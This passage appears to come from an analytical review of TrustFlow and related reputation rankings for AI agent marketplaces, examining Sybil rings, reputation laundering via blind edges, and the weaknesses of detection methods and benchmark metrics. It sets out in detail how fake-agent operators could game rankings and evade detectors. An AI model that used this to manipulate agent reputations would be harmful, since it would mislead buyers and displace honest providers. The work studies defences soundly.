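| Sender and interaction | Projection | Squared gating | Scalar gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance agent, medical text | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
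| Finance agent, finance text | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Finance agent, blind edge | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) | (0.71, 0) |
| Medical agent, medical text | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

In the first two rows, the gates work as intended. The finance agent has no medical reputation, so a medical text passes none to the hub. A finance text passes finance reputation, which doesn't help the hub in medical searches.

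The third row shows a blind edge, one whose content is unavailable to the ranking, for instance because the call was encrypted. TrustFlow estimates the topic by averaging the embeddings of the two agents' profiles. The average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which becomes (0.71, 0.71) after rescaling to length 1. The finance agent's reputation has a component of 0.71 in that direction, so projection passes on 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0.5, 0.5). The hub gains half a unit of medical reputation from an agent that had none. Squared and scalar gating don't create medical reputation here, because each entry they pass on is a fraction of the sender's corresponding entry, and the finance agent's medical entry is zero.

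The operator would gain little by giving this reputation to an honest hub, but could direct the blind calls to an accomplice with a medical profile. The accomplice would then collect the reputation and appear in medical searches. The operator controls the guess by writing both profiles. Seliuchenko lists interactions designed to mislead the guess among the problems that TrustFlow does not handle.

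Blind edges may also be the norm. Seliuchenko's benchmark has 50 agents in eight domains, with 70 edges with text and 612 blind ones, a ratio meant to reflect real conditions. TrustFlow multiplies a blind edge's weight by 0.3, then rescales each sender's weights to add up to 1. If the discount comes before the rescaling, as the description of the weights suggests, it cancels out for a fake agent whose edges are all blind.

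Real domains overlap. In Seliuchenko's data, the cosine similarity between domains is 0.25 to 0.60 even after centring. If the cosine between finance and medicine is c, projection converts one unit of finance reputation into c units of medical reputation when the text is medical, and into (1 + c)/2 units when the edge is blind.

| Cosine between the two domains | Medical reputation passed by a medical text | Medical reputation passed by a blind edge |
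|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 (without centring) | 0.90 | 0.95 |

An operator who wants to move reputation from finance into medicine therefore does better by hiding the content of the calls than by writing medical texts. For closely related domains, projection removes between a fifth and two fifths of the influence, compared with the full unit that a medical agent's medical text would pass. This loss occurs only once, because when the accomplice then calls other fake medical agents about medicine, projection passes on all of its medical reputation.

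### A stricter gate and what it costs

Seliuchenko adds a second gate, which multiplies the output of the first. One version compares the topic distributions of the interaction and of the sender's reputation. A simpler version uses only the angle θ between the sender's reputation and the interaction:

gate = exp(−λ sin²θ)

The operator of the ranking chooses λ, and a higher value makes the gate stricter.

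| Sender's reputation and interaction | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated topics (cosine 0) | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| Different domains, cosine 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.009 |
| Different domains, cosine 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| Blind edge between unrelated domains | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Same domain, loose match (cosine 0.80) | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Exact match (cosine 1) | 1 | 1 |

At λ = 1, more than a third of the reputation still gets through between unrelated topics, while at λ = 5 almost none does. (The formula also returns 1 when the two vectors point in opposite directions, since sin²θ is then 0. Projection blocks such an edge anyway, but squared gating does not.)

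For an exact topic match, the gate is 1 at every value of λ, so changing λ cannot stop a same-domain ring. If the ring's members have the same profile and write texts that match it, every edge inside the ring passes reputation in full, and a closed ring keeps the gain of 6.7 it has under PageRank.

A strict gate can even help such a ring against honest competitors. Honest medical agents write about billing, scheduling and many kinds of illness, so their texts don't match their reputations perfectly. At λ = 5, an honest call with a cosine of 0.80 passes only 17 percent as much influence as a fake call that matches exactly.

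Web data suggests that very close matches deserve suspicion. Qi, Nie and Davison (2007), in *Measuring Similarity to Detect Qualified Links*, labelled 1,247 links by hand, separating genuine recommendations from spam, advertising, navigation and irrelevant links. Topic similarity between the two pages was a poor guide to which links were genuine. Similarity of wording was more informative, but high similarity counted against a link, whereas a topic gate favours close matches. Links between pages with very similar text were mostly not recommendations, because spam and navigation links often connect pages that share much of their content. Calls between agents may differ from web links in this respect, but the finding is a reason not to assume that the closest match is the most trustworthy.

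The stricter gate also blocks honest work across domains. Seliuchenko measured this with precision at five (P@5), the share of the top five search results whose main domain matches the query. On the 70 edges with text, P@5 was 68 percent without the second gate, 76 percent at λ = 1 and 72 percent at λ = 5. Seliuchenko takes this to mean that a mild gate keeps out irrelevant reputation, while a strict one also suppresses legitimate transfers between domains. With ten queries and five results each, these percentages equal 34, 38 and 36 matching results out of 50. The pattern is plausible, but a difference of two results is too small to show which λ is best.

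Customers often hire an agent because they lack its skills, so honest transfers between domains are probably common. The superconductor agent in Chard and colleagues' example is well placed to notice whether a unit converter works, but it has no expertise in unit conversion, so a strict gate would discard most of the evidence from its calls. A topic gate rests on the assumption that only specialists can endorse specialists, which is reasonable for judging a diagnosis but much less so for judging whether a service answers on time.

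*When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) describes a similar tradeoff for agents with a separate trust score for each skill. Letting evidence about one skill count towards another makes better use of scarce data, but it also lets attackers launder reputation. Weighting that evidence by how similar the skills are will do little to prevent this when the skills are close. Zhang and colleagues used such a weight to limit how much reputation agents could carry between topics. In their simulation, attackers succeeded 2.91 percent of the time with the weight and 2.85 percent without it. The attackers moved between two similar topics, code generation and code review, and penalties for proven fraud stopped most of them either way. The researchers suggest that a move from creative writing to code review would test the weight better.

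### Does the gate explain TrustFlow's resistance?

In Seliuchenko's cross-domain test, two finance agents called each other and spammed five hubs, but search precision didn't fall. The proposed explanation is that a finance agent's call to a medical hub is mostly about finance, so it only weakly matches the hub's reputation.

This explanation doesn't fit the update rule. For a call from M to H, the rule computes f(R[M], e), which depends on the caller's reputation. M is a finance agent and the call is about finance, so the match is strong and the gate lets M's reputation through. The hub's reputation affects only the edges on which it is the caller.

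In TrustFlow, as in plain PageRank, reputation flows only from the caller to the called agent, so M gets no reputation from calling the hub under any gate. A weak match with the hub's reputation would matter if reputation also flowed back to the caller, as it can in rankings that ignore the direction of edges. In that case, with a hub reputation of (0, 1) and a finance text, projection would return (0, 0) to the finance agent.

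The explanation also fails for blind edges, even with the flow reversed. The guessed topic is the average of the two profiles, so it lies halfway between finance and medicine. If the hub's reputation points the same way as its profile, the guessed topic matches it strongly, with a cosine of 0.71 for unrelated domains and 0.79 to 0.89 for domains as close as those in the benchmark. The spam calls in the test were probably blind, since Seliuchenko describes the malicious pair's 148 outgoing edges as blind.

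TrustFlow adds to PageRank a limit on how much medical reputation finance agents can give to others. This protects medical searches from a finance ring that promotes an accomplice with a medical profile, to the extent that the gate blocks the transfer. The test didn't measure this protection, because neither of the two fake agents was trying to pass as a medical one. One would expect the test's result from the direction of the edges alone.

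### Squared gating nearly ignores the graph

Squared gating also passes very little reputation when e has many entries of similar size, which the two-domain example does not show. The vector e has length 1, so the squares of its entries add up to 1. With two entries, one can be 1 and the other 0, and a matching edge then passes reputation in full. With 384 entries of similar size, each square is about 1/384, so the gate passes roughly 0.3 percent of the sender's reputation. Seliuchenko notes that the gate passes exactly R/384 if all the entries are equal, but the paper presents this as a strength because it perfectly preserves the direction of R.

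A good topic match only slightly raises the share of reputation that the gate passes. If the embedding entries are normally distributed, the gate passes about 1/384 of the reputation in the sender's own direction when the topic is unrelated and about 3/384 when it matches exactly. It would pass somewhat more for real embeddings with a few large entries. After damping, even if every call matched exactly, an agent would need the entire outgoing weight of about 150 equally reputable agents to double its reputation, and the benchmark has only 50 agents.

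The precision figures are consistent with a gate that makes the edges almost irrelevant:

| Gate | 70 edges with text | The same plus 612 blind edges | 156 edges with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 68% | 78% | 78% |
| Squared gating | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Scalar gating | 74% | 62% | 88% |

More than doubling the number of edges with text changes the results for projection and scalar gating by 10 and 14 percentage points, but has no effect on squared gating. When the vectors are not rescaled between rounds, squared gating settles after 4 rounds, compared with 12 for projection, and leaves the reputations pointing in the same direction as at the start, with a cosine of 1.000. Seliuchenko regards the faster convergence as an advantage, but scores also settle quickly when little reputation passes between agents.

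The strict gate at λ = 5 produced the same P@5 of 72 percent and cosine of 1.000. This suggests that the agents' starting reputations alone, without the graph, would achieve a P@5 of roughly 72 percent. If so, squared gating may resist rings mainly because it ignores everyone's calls, including those from the honest customers whose experience the ranking is supposed to use. The operator of a fake agent would then focus on the public content that determines the agent's starting reputation.

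Projection uses the graph and gains 10 points when the blind edges are added, but part of that gain may be circular. The guessed topic of a blind edge is based partly on the called agent's own profile, so each blind call moves that agent's reputation towards the domain it claims. The benchmark counts a result as correct if the agent's assigned domain matches the query. Moving reputation towards claimed domains therefore improves precision in the benchmark, where the honest agents' profiles are accurate. In an open marketplace, it would also credit a fake agent with whatever expertise its profile claims.

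An operator can check for both problems by removing all the edges and recomputing the ranking. If the results barely change, the ranking relies on what agents publish about themselves. If they do change, removing only the blind edges and recomputing shows how much of the difference comes from guessed topics.

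## Why fake edges within a domain resemble legitimate work

A topic gate passes a same-domain ring's reputation in full because the ring's calls match the expertise its members claim. A defender could instead try to find and delete the fake edges, but this works only if they differ visibly from honest ones. The likelihood ratio measures how informative a feature is. It is the share of fake edges with the feature divided by the share of honest edges with it. Multiplying the prior odds that an edge is fake by this ratio gives the odds after the defender sees the feature.

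### What an edge's topic reveals

Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of edges are fake, and that 80 percent of fake edges but only 10 percent of honest ones cross domains. The likelihood ratio for crossing domains is then 8, and about 30 percent of cross-domain edges are fake. If the ring's operator moves all its activity inside one domain, this evidence disappears. The table shows both cases for 10,000 edges.

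| Ring's behaviour | Type of edge | Fake | Honest | Probability of being fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly crosses domains | Cross-domain | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| Mostly crosses domains | Same-domain | 100 | 8,550 | 1.2% |
| Stays inside the domain | Cross-domain | 0 | 950 | 0% |
| Stays inside the domain | Same-domain | 500 | 8,550 | 5.5% |

After the attacker moves all the fake edges within domains, 5.5 percent of same-domain edges are fake, barely above the 5 percent the defender started with. A filter against cross-domain edges now deletes 950 honest edges and no fake ones.

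Better topic classification would not help much. If every fake edge stays inside the domain, the likelihood ratio of a same-domain edge is 1 divided by the share of honest edges that also stay inside, here 1/0.9 = 1.11. Even if half of all honest edges crossed domains, the ratio would be only 2, and the probability that a same-domain edge is fake would be 9.5 percent. The operator can bring the ratio to 1 by sending one call in ten to another domain, as honest agents do.

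Looking at many edges of the same agent helps a little. Ten same-domain edges in a row would have a combined ratio of 2.9 if they were independent evidence, but they aren't, because some honest agents never leave their domain. If 30 percent of honest agents are such specialists, the ratio can't exceed 1/0.3 = 3.3, however many edges the defender examines. An agent with a 5 percent prior probability of being fake would then reach 15 percent at most.

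Seliuchenko calls same-domain Sybil attacks the hardest to resist because their edges are "indistinguishable from legitimate interactions". On blind edges, TrustFlow infers the topic from the two agents' profiles, so the operator of a medical ring doesn't have to write anything about medicine. However, a defender can look at where an edge lies in the graph as well as at its topic.

### Rings that look like communities

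SybilGuard, SybilLimit, SybilRank and related methods use the structure of social networks to look for Sybil identities. They assume that an attacker can create any number of fake accounts and links among them, but can persuade few honest users to connect to those accounts. As a result, only a few links, called attack edges, join the fake region to the honest one. Most of these methods also assume that the honest region is fast-mixing, meaning that a short random walk can end almost anywhere in it.

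*SoK*, a 2013 survey of these methods by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, explains how SybilLimit uses the two assumptions. In a network with m links, each of two accounts starts about √m random walks and records the last link of each. If both accounts are in the same fast-mixing region, their records share at least one link about 63 percent of the time, and refinements of the test bring this close to certainty. A fake account's walks mostly end among other fakes, so its record seldom overlaps with an honest account's. SybilRank instead starts short walks from several trusted accounts and ranks every account by how often the walks reach it, divided by its number of links.

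Unlike a friendship, a call doesn't need the consent of both sides, so a ring can use hub spam to create as many edges to honest agents as it likes. Only the edges from honest agents into the ring are scarce, so a defender who adapts these methods to agent calls has to follow edges only from caller to called agent.

Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit, SybilInfer and SumUp. They found that all four rank accounts by how well they connect to a trusted account, and so in effect search for the community around it. In a test network with two communities of 256 accounts each, the four rankings agreed most closely on which accounts were in the top 256, and these were mainly the trusted account's own community. The order of accounts within that community, and outside it, differed widely between methods. An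 ordinary community-detection algorithm performed about as well as the specialised methods.

This makes the methods unreliable when honest users form several communities. Viswanath and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen fake account ranks below a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They built a network of 512 honest accounts with about 3,900 links and attached 256 fake accounts to it with 40 random links. Then they rewired the honest links step by step, keeping the number of links per account the same, until only five connected the two halves of the honest network. Accuracy fell to nearly 0.5. By then, about 20 of the attack edges led into the trusted account's half, so the fakes were better connected to that half than the other honest accounts were with their five links.

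The methods were also less accurate in real networks that divided more strongly into communities. Across eight networks, including email, co-authorship and Facebook networks, the correlation between community strength and accuracy was −0.81. Each network had a fake region attached that was a quarter of its size, with attack edges equal to 5 percent of its honest links.

A marketplace of specialists is likely to divide by domain in a similar way. Seen from a trusted medical agent, honest finance agents are a separate region with few connections, much like a Sybil region. A medical ring can look for customers close to the trusted agent. Viswanath and colleagues tested this kind of targeting by placing a fixed number of attack edges at random among the k accounts nearest to the trusted one. Accuracy fell as k shrank. In a Facebook network of 514 graduate students, it dropped well below 0.5,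 so the methods ranked fake accounts above honest ones.

One suggestion is to give Sybil detection methods a known honest or known fake account in every community. For agents, this would mean having trusted agents in every domain, which would keep honest finance agents from looking like Sybils. It would help much less against a ring that has already attached itself to the trusted agents' community.

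### How many attack edges hide a fake region

Alvisi and colleagues calculated how much effort an attacker needs to make a fake region inconspicuous. Their attacker copies the entire honest network, then tries to create links between the copy and the original, called attack edges. The copy matches the original's distribution of links per account without any attack edges, and one attack edge is enough to keep the network's diameter to at most twice its original value.

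Conductance is harder to fake. A group's conductance is the number of links leaving it, divided by the sum of its members' link counts. A network's conductance is the lowest value for any group whose sum is at most half the network's total, so a low value reveals a bottleneck. In a Facebook network of 63,392 users and 816,886 links, the estimated conductance was 0.020. Attaching a fake copy of the network through 8,119 attack edges lowered it to 0.005, but with 81,434 attack edges it returned to 0.020. An attacker who obtains one attack edge for every ten honest links can therefore hide the bottleneck. SybilLimit worked very well against the weaker attack but quickly lost precision as the number of attack edges grew.

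Real attackers have also used a much simpler method. On the Chinese social network RenRen, fake accounts rarely linked to each other and instead befriended many honest users. When Alvisi and colleagues simulated this attack on the Facebook network, five detection methods had accuracies between 0.34 and 0.49, all worse than guessing. The equivalent for agents is a set of fake agents that each win real customers without forming a ring. They would give up the ring's gain of 6.7, but searching for a separate fake region would not find them.

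Alvisi and colleagues report that a simple rule did identify more than 98 percent of RenRen's fakes, with less than 0.5 percent false positives. It flagged users if honest and fake recipients together accepted fewer than half of their friend requests and if their friends were rarely friends with each other. They also note that an attacker can evade the rule by sending requests to its own accounts. If honest users accept 10 percent of a fake's requests, the fake needs eight fake friends for every honest one to reach an acceptance rate of 50 percent, with 9 acceptances out of 18 requests. (The survey gives seven, which falls just short.) These links between fakes create the dense region that the structural methods can find, so Alvisi and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of check.

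### Honest specialists form tight groups too

Six agents that interpret a rare type of medical scan may call each other constantly, because no other agent can check their work. They form a dense, reciprocal group with few outside connections, so a detector that measures only density would flag them as a ring. A fairer test compares how often agents call each other with how often their field's structure predicts they would.

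Academic publishing is a useful case because it has rings within fields and a published list of suspected ones. A journal's impact factor depends on the citations that its articles from the previous two years receive in a given year. Some journals raise it by exchanging citations, and Clarivate, which publishes impact factors, suspends journals whose citation patterns it considers anomalous. *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* (Kojaku, Livan and Masuda, 2020) introduces CIDRE, an algorithm for finding such groups.

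CIDRE first divides the journals into blocks that roughly correspond to research fields. It then predicts the number of citations from journal i to journal j:

expected = (citations i gives × citations j receives × citations from i's block to j's block) / (all citations i's block gives × all citations j's block receives)

The same formula works for agent calls. Suppose A and B each make 100 calls and receive 100. In a large field whose agents make and receive a total of 10,000 calls each way, 8,000 of them within the field, the expected number of calls from A to B is 0.8. In a small field with 1,000 calls each way, 800 of them internal, it is 8. Eight calls from A to B are normal between specialists in the small field but very unusual in the large one. CIDRE raises expected values below 1 to 1, so it uses 1 for the large field. Under its statistical model, eight or more calls would then occur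 in about 0.001 percent of cases in the large field and 55 percent in the small one.

The algorithm keeps edges that significantly exceed the prediction if more than half of their citations fall within the two years that count. For each journal, it computes the share of citations given that are excessive citations to others in the group, and the share of citations received that are excessive citations from them. It repeatedly removes journals whose shares are both below 15 percent. Each connected group that remains is reportable if its members exchange at least 50 citations.

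On a network of 48,821 journals, CIDRE found 12 of the 22 groups that Clarivate or its predecessor had suspended, 10 of them before the suspension. Three standard community-detection algorithms found none, even when Kojaku and colleagues restricted two of them to very small communities. Communities are normal in science, and these algorithms cannot separate an anomalous group from the field around it.

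CIDRE also flagged 159 groups that had not been suspended, and some have harmless explanations. In one group of crystallography journals, 94 percent of the citations that the main recipient got from the others went to a single paper describing widely used software. The journals' guidelines required authors who used the software to cite that paper. In literary studies, the *Keats-Shelley Journal* published an annual bibliography that cited seven other journals 119 times. Without those citations, the seven journals' impact factors would have fallen by at least 57 percent. Kojaku and colleagues warn against using CIDRE for automated decisions.

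A defender who applies the formula to agents also has to prevent the ring from being treated as its own field. Suppose five agents in a ring each make 100 calls, 25 to each of the other four. If the algorithm puts the ring into a separate block, the formula predicts 100 × 100 × 500 / (500 × 500) = 20 calls from each agent to each partner. A count of 25 or more would occur by chance 16 percent of the time, so the ring would look normal. Kojaku and colleagues fitted their blocks to 20 years of combined data, which should make it harder for a short-lived ring to define a block. Fitting the blocks to data from before the suspected agents arrived would be even safer.

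### How often a flag is right

CIDRE did much worse in a later test on open citation data, where it found none of 15 pairs of journals that Clarivate had named between 2018 and 2023 (Mohasel Arjomandi 2026, *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?*). Some citations were missing from the data, but in two well-documented cases the algorithm itself was at fault. In one of them, excessive citations made up 83 percent of the citations a small journal received but under 6 percent of those a large journal gave. CIDRE removed the large journal because its share was below 15 percent, which left the small one without a partner. A hijacked hub that promotes a single fake agent would escape detection in the same way.

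Lowering the threshold for the giving journal did not help, because the pairs then ended up inside much larger groups. At a threshold of 1 percent, the largest group had 3,056 journals. Dropping the group requirement and looking only at recipients did help. This version flags a journal if at least 50 of the citations it receives, and at least 15 percent of them, are excessive. It flagged 10 of 28 journals (36 percent) that Clarivate had listed for this kind of manipulation, compared with 3.4 percent of all journals.

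This gives a likelihood ratio of about 10, better than the 8 in the cross-domain example. Even so, about 1,000 journals were flagged (3.4 percent of 29,611), and only about 1 percent of those were on Clarivate's list. Some of the rest may be manipulators that Clarivate missed, but a defender who removed every agent flagged on similar evidence would probably remove many honest ones. The ratio is also partly due to size, because larger journals reach 50 excessive citations more easily. It drops to 5 when the listed journals are compared with unlisted journals of similar size.

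Mohasel Arjomandi also found that articles in flagged pairs had less similar titles than those in comparison pairs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.084 compared with 0.133. Each citing article typically cited the recipient journal about twice, compared with 1.3 times in the comparison pairs. If many of the flagged pairs are manipulated, journals seem to sacrifice some relevance when they inflate each other's citations, which an operator of fake agents may not have to do.

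### When the interactions are machine-written

A language model can write a plausible medical question for one fake agent and a competent answer for another. The best evidence that people can't recognise such text comes from product reviews. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) mixed 25 genuine Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products with 25 written by OpenAI's o1 model. They prompted o1 for varied lengths, a casual tone and about five mistakes in every ten reviews. People classified 50.8 percent of the reviews correctly, and language models did no better. People were too suspicious of positive reviews, while the models tended to classify most reviews as genuine.

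If the errors were evenly divided, an accuracy of 50.8 percent would mean a likelihood ratio of 1.03. A reader's judgement that a review is fake would then raise the probability that it is fake from 5 to 5.2 percent.

The machine-written reviews averaged 66 words and the genuine ones 36. Meng and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in length, but a test with only 25 reviews of each kind could easily have missed a real one. A detector trained on many examples might use such differences. Meng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a trained detector caught machine-written reviews that people missed, and others in which detectors failed when the model that wrote the text was unknown.

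Even a perfect detector of machine-written text could not tell fake calls from honest ones, because honest agents' calls are machine-written too. The members of a ring can do real work for each other. If one fake medical agent asks another about a drug interaction and gets a correct answer, the call differs from an honest one only in that nobody needed the answer. Reviews of kitchen goods are an imperfect substitute for calls between agents, because a defender can sometimes check the result of a call. But checking would not expose this call, since the answer is correct.

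In some systems, the operator needs no text. On ERC-8004, the public agent registry, the stored part of a rating is a score and two short tags. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that between 98.7 and 100 percent of ratings, depending on the blockchain, had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. The median fee for submitting a rating was between 0.27 and 5.5 cents. An operator can make such a rating match any domain by choosing the tag.

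### What the ring as a whole can reveal

The members of a ring share an operator, which can leave traces across many edges even when each edge looks normal by itself. Xiong and colleagues observed groups of reviewers that moved through long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and tags, and many reviewers got their first funds from a common source. Ring members may also start and stop their calls together and lack customers outside the group.

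Suppose that 5 percent of all tight groups are rings, and that a defender measures two features:

| Feature | Rings | Honest groups | Likelihood ratio | Probability of being a ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All members registered within an hour | 60% | 3% | 20 | 51% |
| No outside customers | 90% | 30% | 3 | 14% |
| Both, if independent | 54% | 0.9% | 60 | 76% |

In this invented example, the features of a group are far more informative than the topic of an edge. But it is risky to assume that the features are independent, because a company that launches five cooperating agents on the same day has both for innocent reasons. If two thirds of the honest groups that registered within an hour also lack outside customers, 2 percent of honest groups have both features, which lowers the likelihood ratio to 27 and the probability to 59 percent. A defender should therefore count how often honest groups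 have both features instead of multiplying separate ratios.

Shared ownership isn't proof of fraud either. Viswanath and colleagues note that people have legitimate reasons to keep several identities, and suggest limiting what extra identities can gain instead of banning them. One of the defences Seliuchenko lists does this by discounting edges between agents that share API keys, wallet addresses or registration details. This is largely fair to a company that runs several agents, since their calls to each other are not independent endorsements. The discount has to come after the ranking rescales each agent's outgoing weights, or it cancels out for a closed ring. Multiplying the rescaled weights by 0.3 cuts the ring's gain from 6.7 to 1/(1 − 0.85 × 0.3) = 1.3.

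With some effort, an operator can hide most of these traces by registering agents over several months, varying the timing of their calls and funding them separately. A lack of outside customers is harder to disguise, and *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) makes use of this by rating providers through payment paths that start from a buyer's trusted network. But a ring that attracts a few honest customers with a free trial is no longer isolated, and those customers' calls also raise its reputation.

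Real customers, however, find out how good the work is. In a simulated used-car market in *Agent Bazaar* (2026), a single operator ran some of the 12 sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. All the sellers were language models, and 12 buyer agents rated them after each purchase. Honest sellers kept almost perfect reputations, while the Sybils' fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. The buyers didn't use this difference systematically. When nine of the 12 sellers were Sybils, those nine still took 10 to 17 percent of revenue. The experiment was small, with three runs per setting. Its Sybils also got low ratings because they sold bad cars, so a ring that served its few real customers well would keep its good ratings.

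## Testing a ranking against both kinds of attack

If the calculations so far are right, a topic gate limits what a finance ring can do to medical searches but hardly limits a medical ring. Seliuchenko ran both kinds of attack on TrustFlow's benchmark, which provides the most direct evidence. Precision stayed the same under the cross-domain attack and fell slightly under the same-domain one. This pattern is expected, but it rests on two search results, and precision can count a successful fake as a correct answer.

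### TrustFlow's attack experiments

The benchmark's eight domains are medicine, law, finance, coding, cybersecurity, education, creative work and data science. Two of the ten queries (biostatistics and legal technology) span two domains. Of the benchmark's 50 agents, five are hubs, 39 are moderately active, four are nearly dormant and two are malicious. Seliuchenko computed P@5 with and without each attack on the full graph, which has 70 edges with text and 612 blind ones.

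In the cross-domain attack, two finance agents made 30 heavily weighted edges to each other and 82 calls to the five hubs. In the same-domain attack, two medical agents made 40 edges to each other and also called four medical agents. Seliuchenko also tested a "vote ring" of five finance agents in a closed loop, and reputation laundering, in which a malicious agent calls a clean intermediary that calls a hub.

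| Attack | Edges among the fakes | Calls to others | P@5 | Correct results out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78% | 39 |
| Cross-domain, two finance agents | 30 | 82, to five hubs | 78% | 39 |
| Same-domain, two medical agents | 40 | To four medical agents, number not stated | 74% | 37 |
| Laundering through an intermediary | – | Number not stated | 78% | 39 |
| Vote ring, five finance agents | 75 | None mentioned | 80% | 40 |

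Seliuchenko concludes that TrustFlow structurally resists cross-domain attacks and laundering, and that damping bounds the harm from the other two attacks. Seliuchenko also reports that no attack moved P@5 by more than 4 points under any gate, but gives no separate figures. Squared gating almost guaranteed this result, because it passes hardly any reputation along an edge.

The laundering test is weak for the same reason as the cross-domain one. The malicious agent only sends reputation, and the chain ends at an honest hub, so the attacker has nothing to gain. Seliuchenko notes that the attack does inflate the intermediary's reputation, which an operator who owned the intermediary would consider a success.

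### What two search results can show

The results of the cross-domain and same-domain attacks differ by only two slots out of 50. Seliuchenko reports one number per attack, with no repeated runs and no results for individual queries.

Losing two slots could be serious if both came from the same query, because that query's precision would have fallen by 40 points, for instance from five correct results to three. With ten queries for eight domains, an attack on one domain may affect only one or two queries, and averaging over all ten makes the damage look small. A query could lose all five of its correct results and P@5 would fall by only 10 points.

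If we treat the ten queries as a sample of everything users might search for, the loss of two slots could also be chance. The evidence for a real effect is strongest if two queries lost one slot each and the other eight didn't change. Even then, the average change has a standard error of 2.7 points and a 95 percent confidence interval from −10 to +2. Any other distribution of the loss gives a wider interval.

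The two attacks differ in more than domain. The cross-domain pair, both finance agents, called five hubs, while the medical pair called four agents that may not have been hubs. Seliuchenko doesn't list the hubs' domains, so one of the five might be a finance agent, which would make part of the "cross-domain" attack same-domain. The two pairs also divided their calls differently. The finance pair kept 30 of its 112 edges inside the ring. If all edges had equal weight, w would be 0.27 and the gain only 1.3, although the extra weight on the ring's own edges would raise both figures. For the medical pair, w can't be calculated without the number of outside calls.

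The baseline may also contain attacks. Two of the 50 agents are malicious from the start, and Seliuchenko mentions elsewhere that two malicious agents made 148 blind calls. If those calls are among the 612 blind edges in the benchmark's "no attack" condition, the attackers made nearly a quarter of those edges.

Another problem is that the attack tests probably used the version of TrustFlow that rescales every reputation vector to length 1 after each round. They start from 78 percent, which is what projection reaches on the full graph of 682 edges with rescaling. Without rescaling, it reaches 72 percent. Rescaling gives every agent the same total reputation, so a ring can turn its members' vectors towards a topic but can't make them longer, and the gain of 6.7 can't occur. The finding that two malicious agents ranked 39th and 42nd out of 50 must come from a different calculation, because ranking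 agents by total reputation requires vectors of different lengths.

### When a fake counts as a correct result

P@5 has a deeper flaw as a measure of attacks, because it depends only on each agent's domain. A fake medical agent in the medical top five counts as a hit unless Seliuchenko excluded the fakes, and the paper doesn't mention excluding them.

Suppose five honest medical agents fill the top five for a medical query, and two fake medical agents then push two of them out. P@5 stays at 100 percent because the fakes also count as medical agents. If a fake instead replaces a law agent that was there by mistake, P@5 rises. P@5 therefore doesn't capture the main harm of a same-domain attack, which is that a fake takes an honest specialist's place.

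The benchmark's small size makes this worse. It has fifty agents in eight domains, or about six per domain. If two of medicine's six agents are fakes, only four are honest, so a ranking can get a perfect score on a medical query only by putting at least one fake in the top five.

The vote ring fits this explanation. Five finance agents that lift each other into the finance top five would give that query a perfect score, and P@5 rose from 39 correct results to 40. The fakes may not have caused the rise, since the extra correct result could be an honest agent or belong to another query. But by calculation a closed loop should gain more than any other attack, and it produced the best precision in the table.

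If medical fakes count as correct, they can't lower P@5 by entering the medical top five, which makes the fall to 74 percent harder to explain. Either Seliuchenko scored them as errors, or the two lost slots have another cause. For example, the attack may have pushed a medical agent, fake or honest, into the education results. The only measured harm from the same-domain attack would then have occurred outside the medical domain.

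A fake agent's overall rank doesn't show how it ranks within its domain. Seliuchenko reports that malicious agents ranked in the bottom 30 percent overall under every gate, but a buyer looking for a medical agent compares medical agents with each other. In a domain of six agents, one that ranks 39th out of 50 overall can still rank first.

### AgentRank-UC's Sybil simulation

Krishnamachari and Rajesh measured the fake agents directly. They tested AgentRank-UC, which combines popularity with performance, against a ring of five to ten agents that preferred to call each other. The simulation had three types of task and ran for 36 rounds. After the first five rounds, callers considered the current ranking when choosing whom to call, so a ring that rose in the ranking could attract honest callers.

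The researchers compared AgentRank-UC with its two components and with a simple ranking by observed success rate. Each cell gives the results for the three tasks in order.

| Ranking | Ring's share of all reputation | True competence of the ten highest-ranked honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Usage only | 14%, 16%, 17% | 0.83, 0.77, 0.79 |
| AgentRank-UC | 11%, 12%, 12% | 0.85, 0.81, 0.83 |
| Competence only | 8%, 9%, 8% | 0.86, 0.84, 0.82 |
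| Observed success rate | 7%, 7%, 6% | 0.88, 0.88, 0.87 |

AgentRank-UC reduced the ring's share by about a quarter compared with ranking by usage alone. Ranking by competence alone reduced it by nearly half, so in this test the usage component made the ranking easier to manipulate. If the population was 100, as in the paper's other experiments, a ring of five to ten agents with average reputation would hold 5 to 10 percent of the total. AgentRank-UC gave the ring 11 or 12 percent, although its members' work was worse than average.

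The fake agents' poor work also made the test easier. The researchers lowered the fakes' competence scores by building them to succeed only about half the time and to be slightly slower and riskier than average. Callers reported the results truthfully. A ring that did decent work for its few real customers, or reported false successes for its own members, would have avoided this penalty.

A ring's total share doesn't show whether any fake reached the top of the list. Ten fakes with 1.2 percent each might all rank in the middle, while the same 12 percent concentrated on one agent, as in the star-shaped attack, could put it first. The competence column covers the ten highest-ranked honest agents, so it shows how well the ranking ordered honest agents but not how many of them lost top-ten places to fakes. Krishanamachari and Rajesh report no repeated runs, and they didn't vary the ring's domain.

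### Matching the two attacks

A better test changes only the domain of the fake agents. For example, the attacker can have nine helpers and one agent to promote, called the candidate. The candidate always has a medical profile, and the attacker tries to get it into the top five for medical queries. The helpers are medical agents in the same-domain version and finance agents in the cross-domain version.

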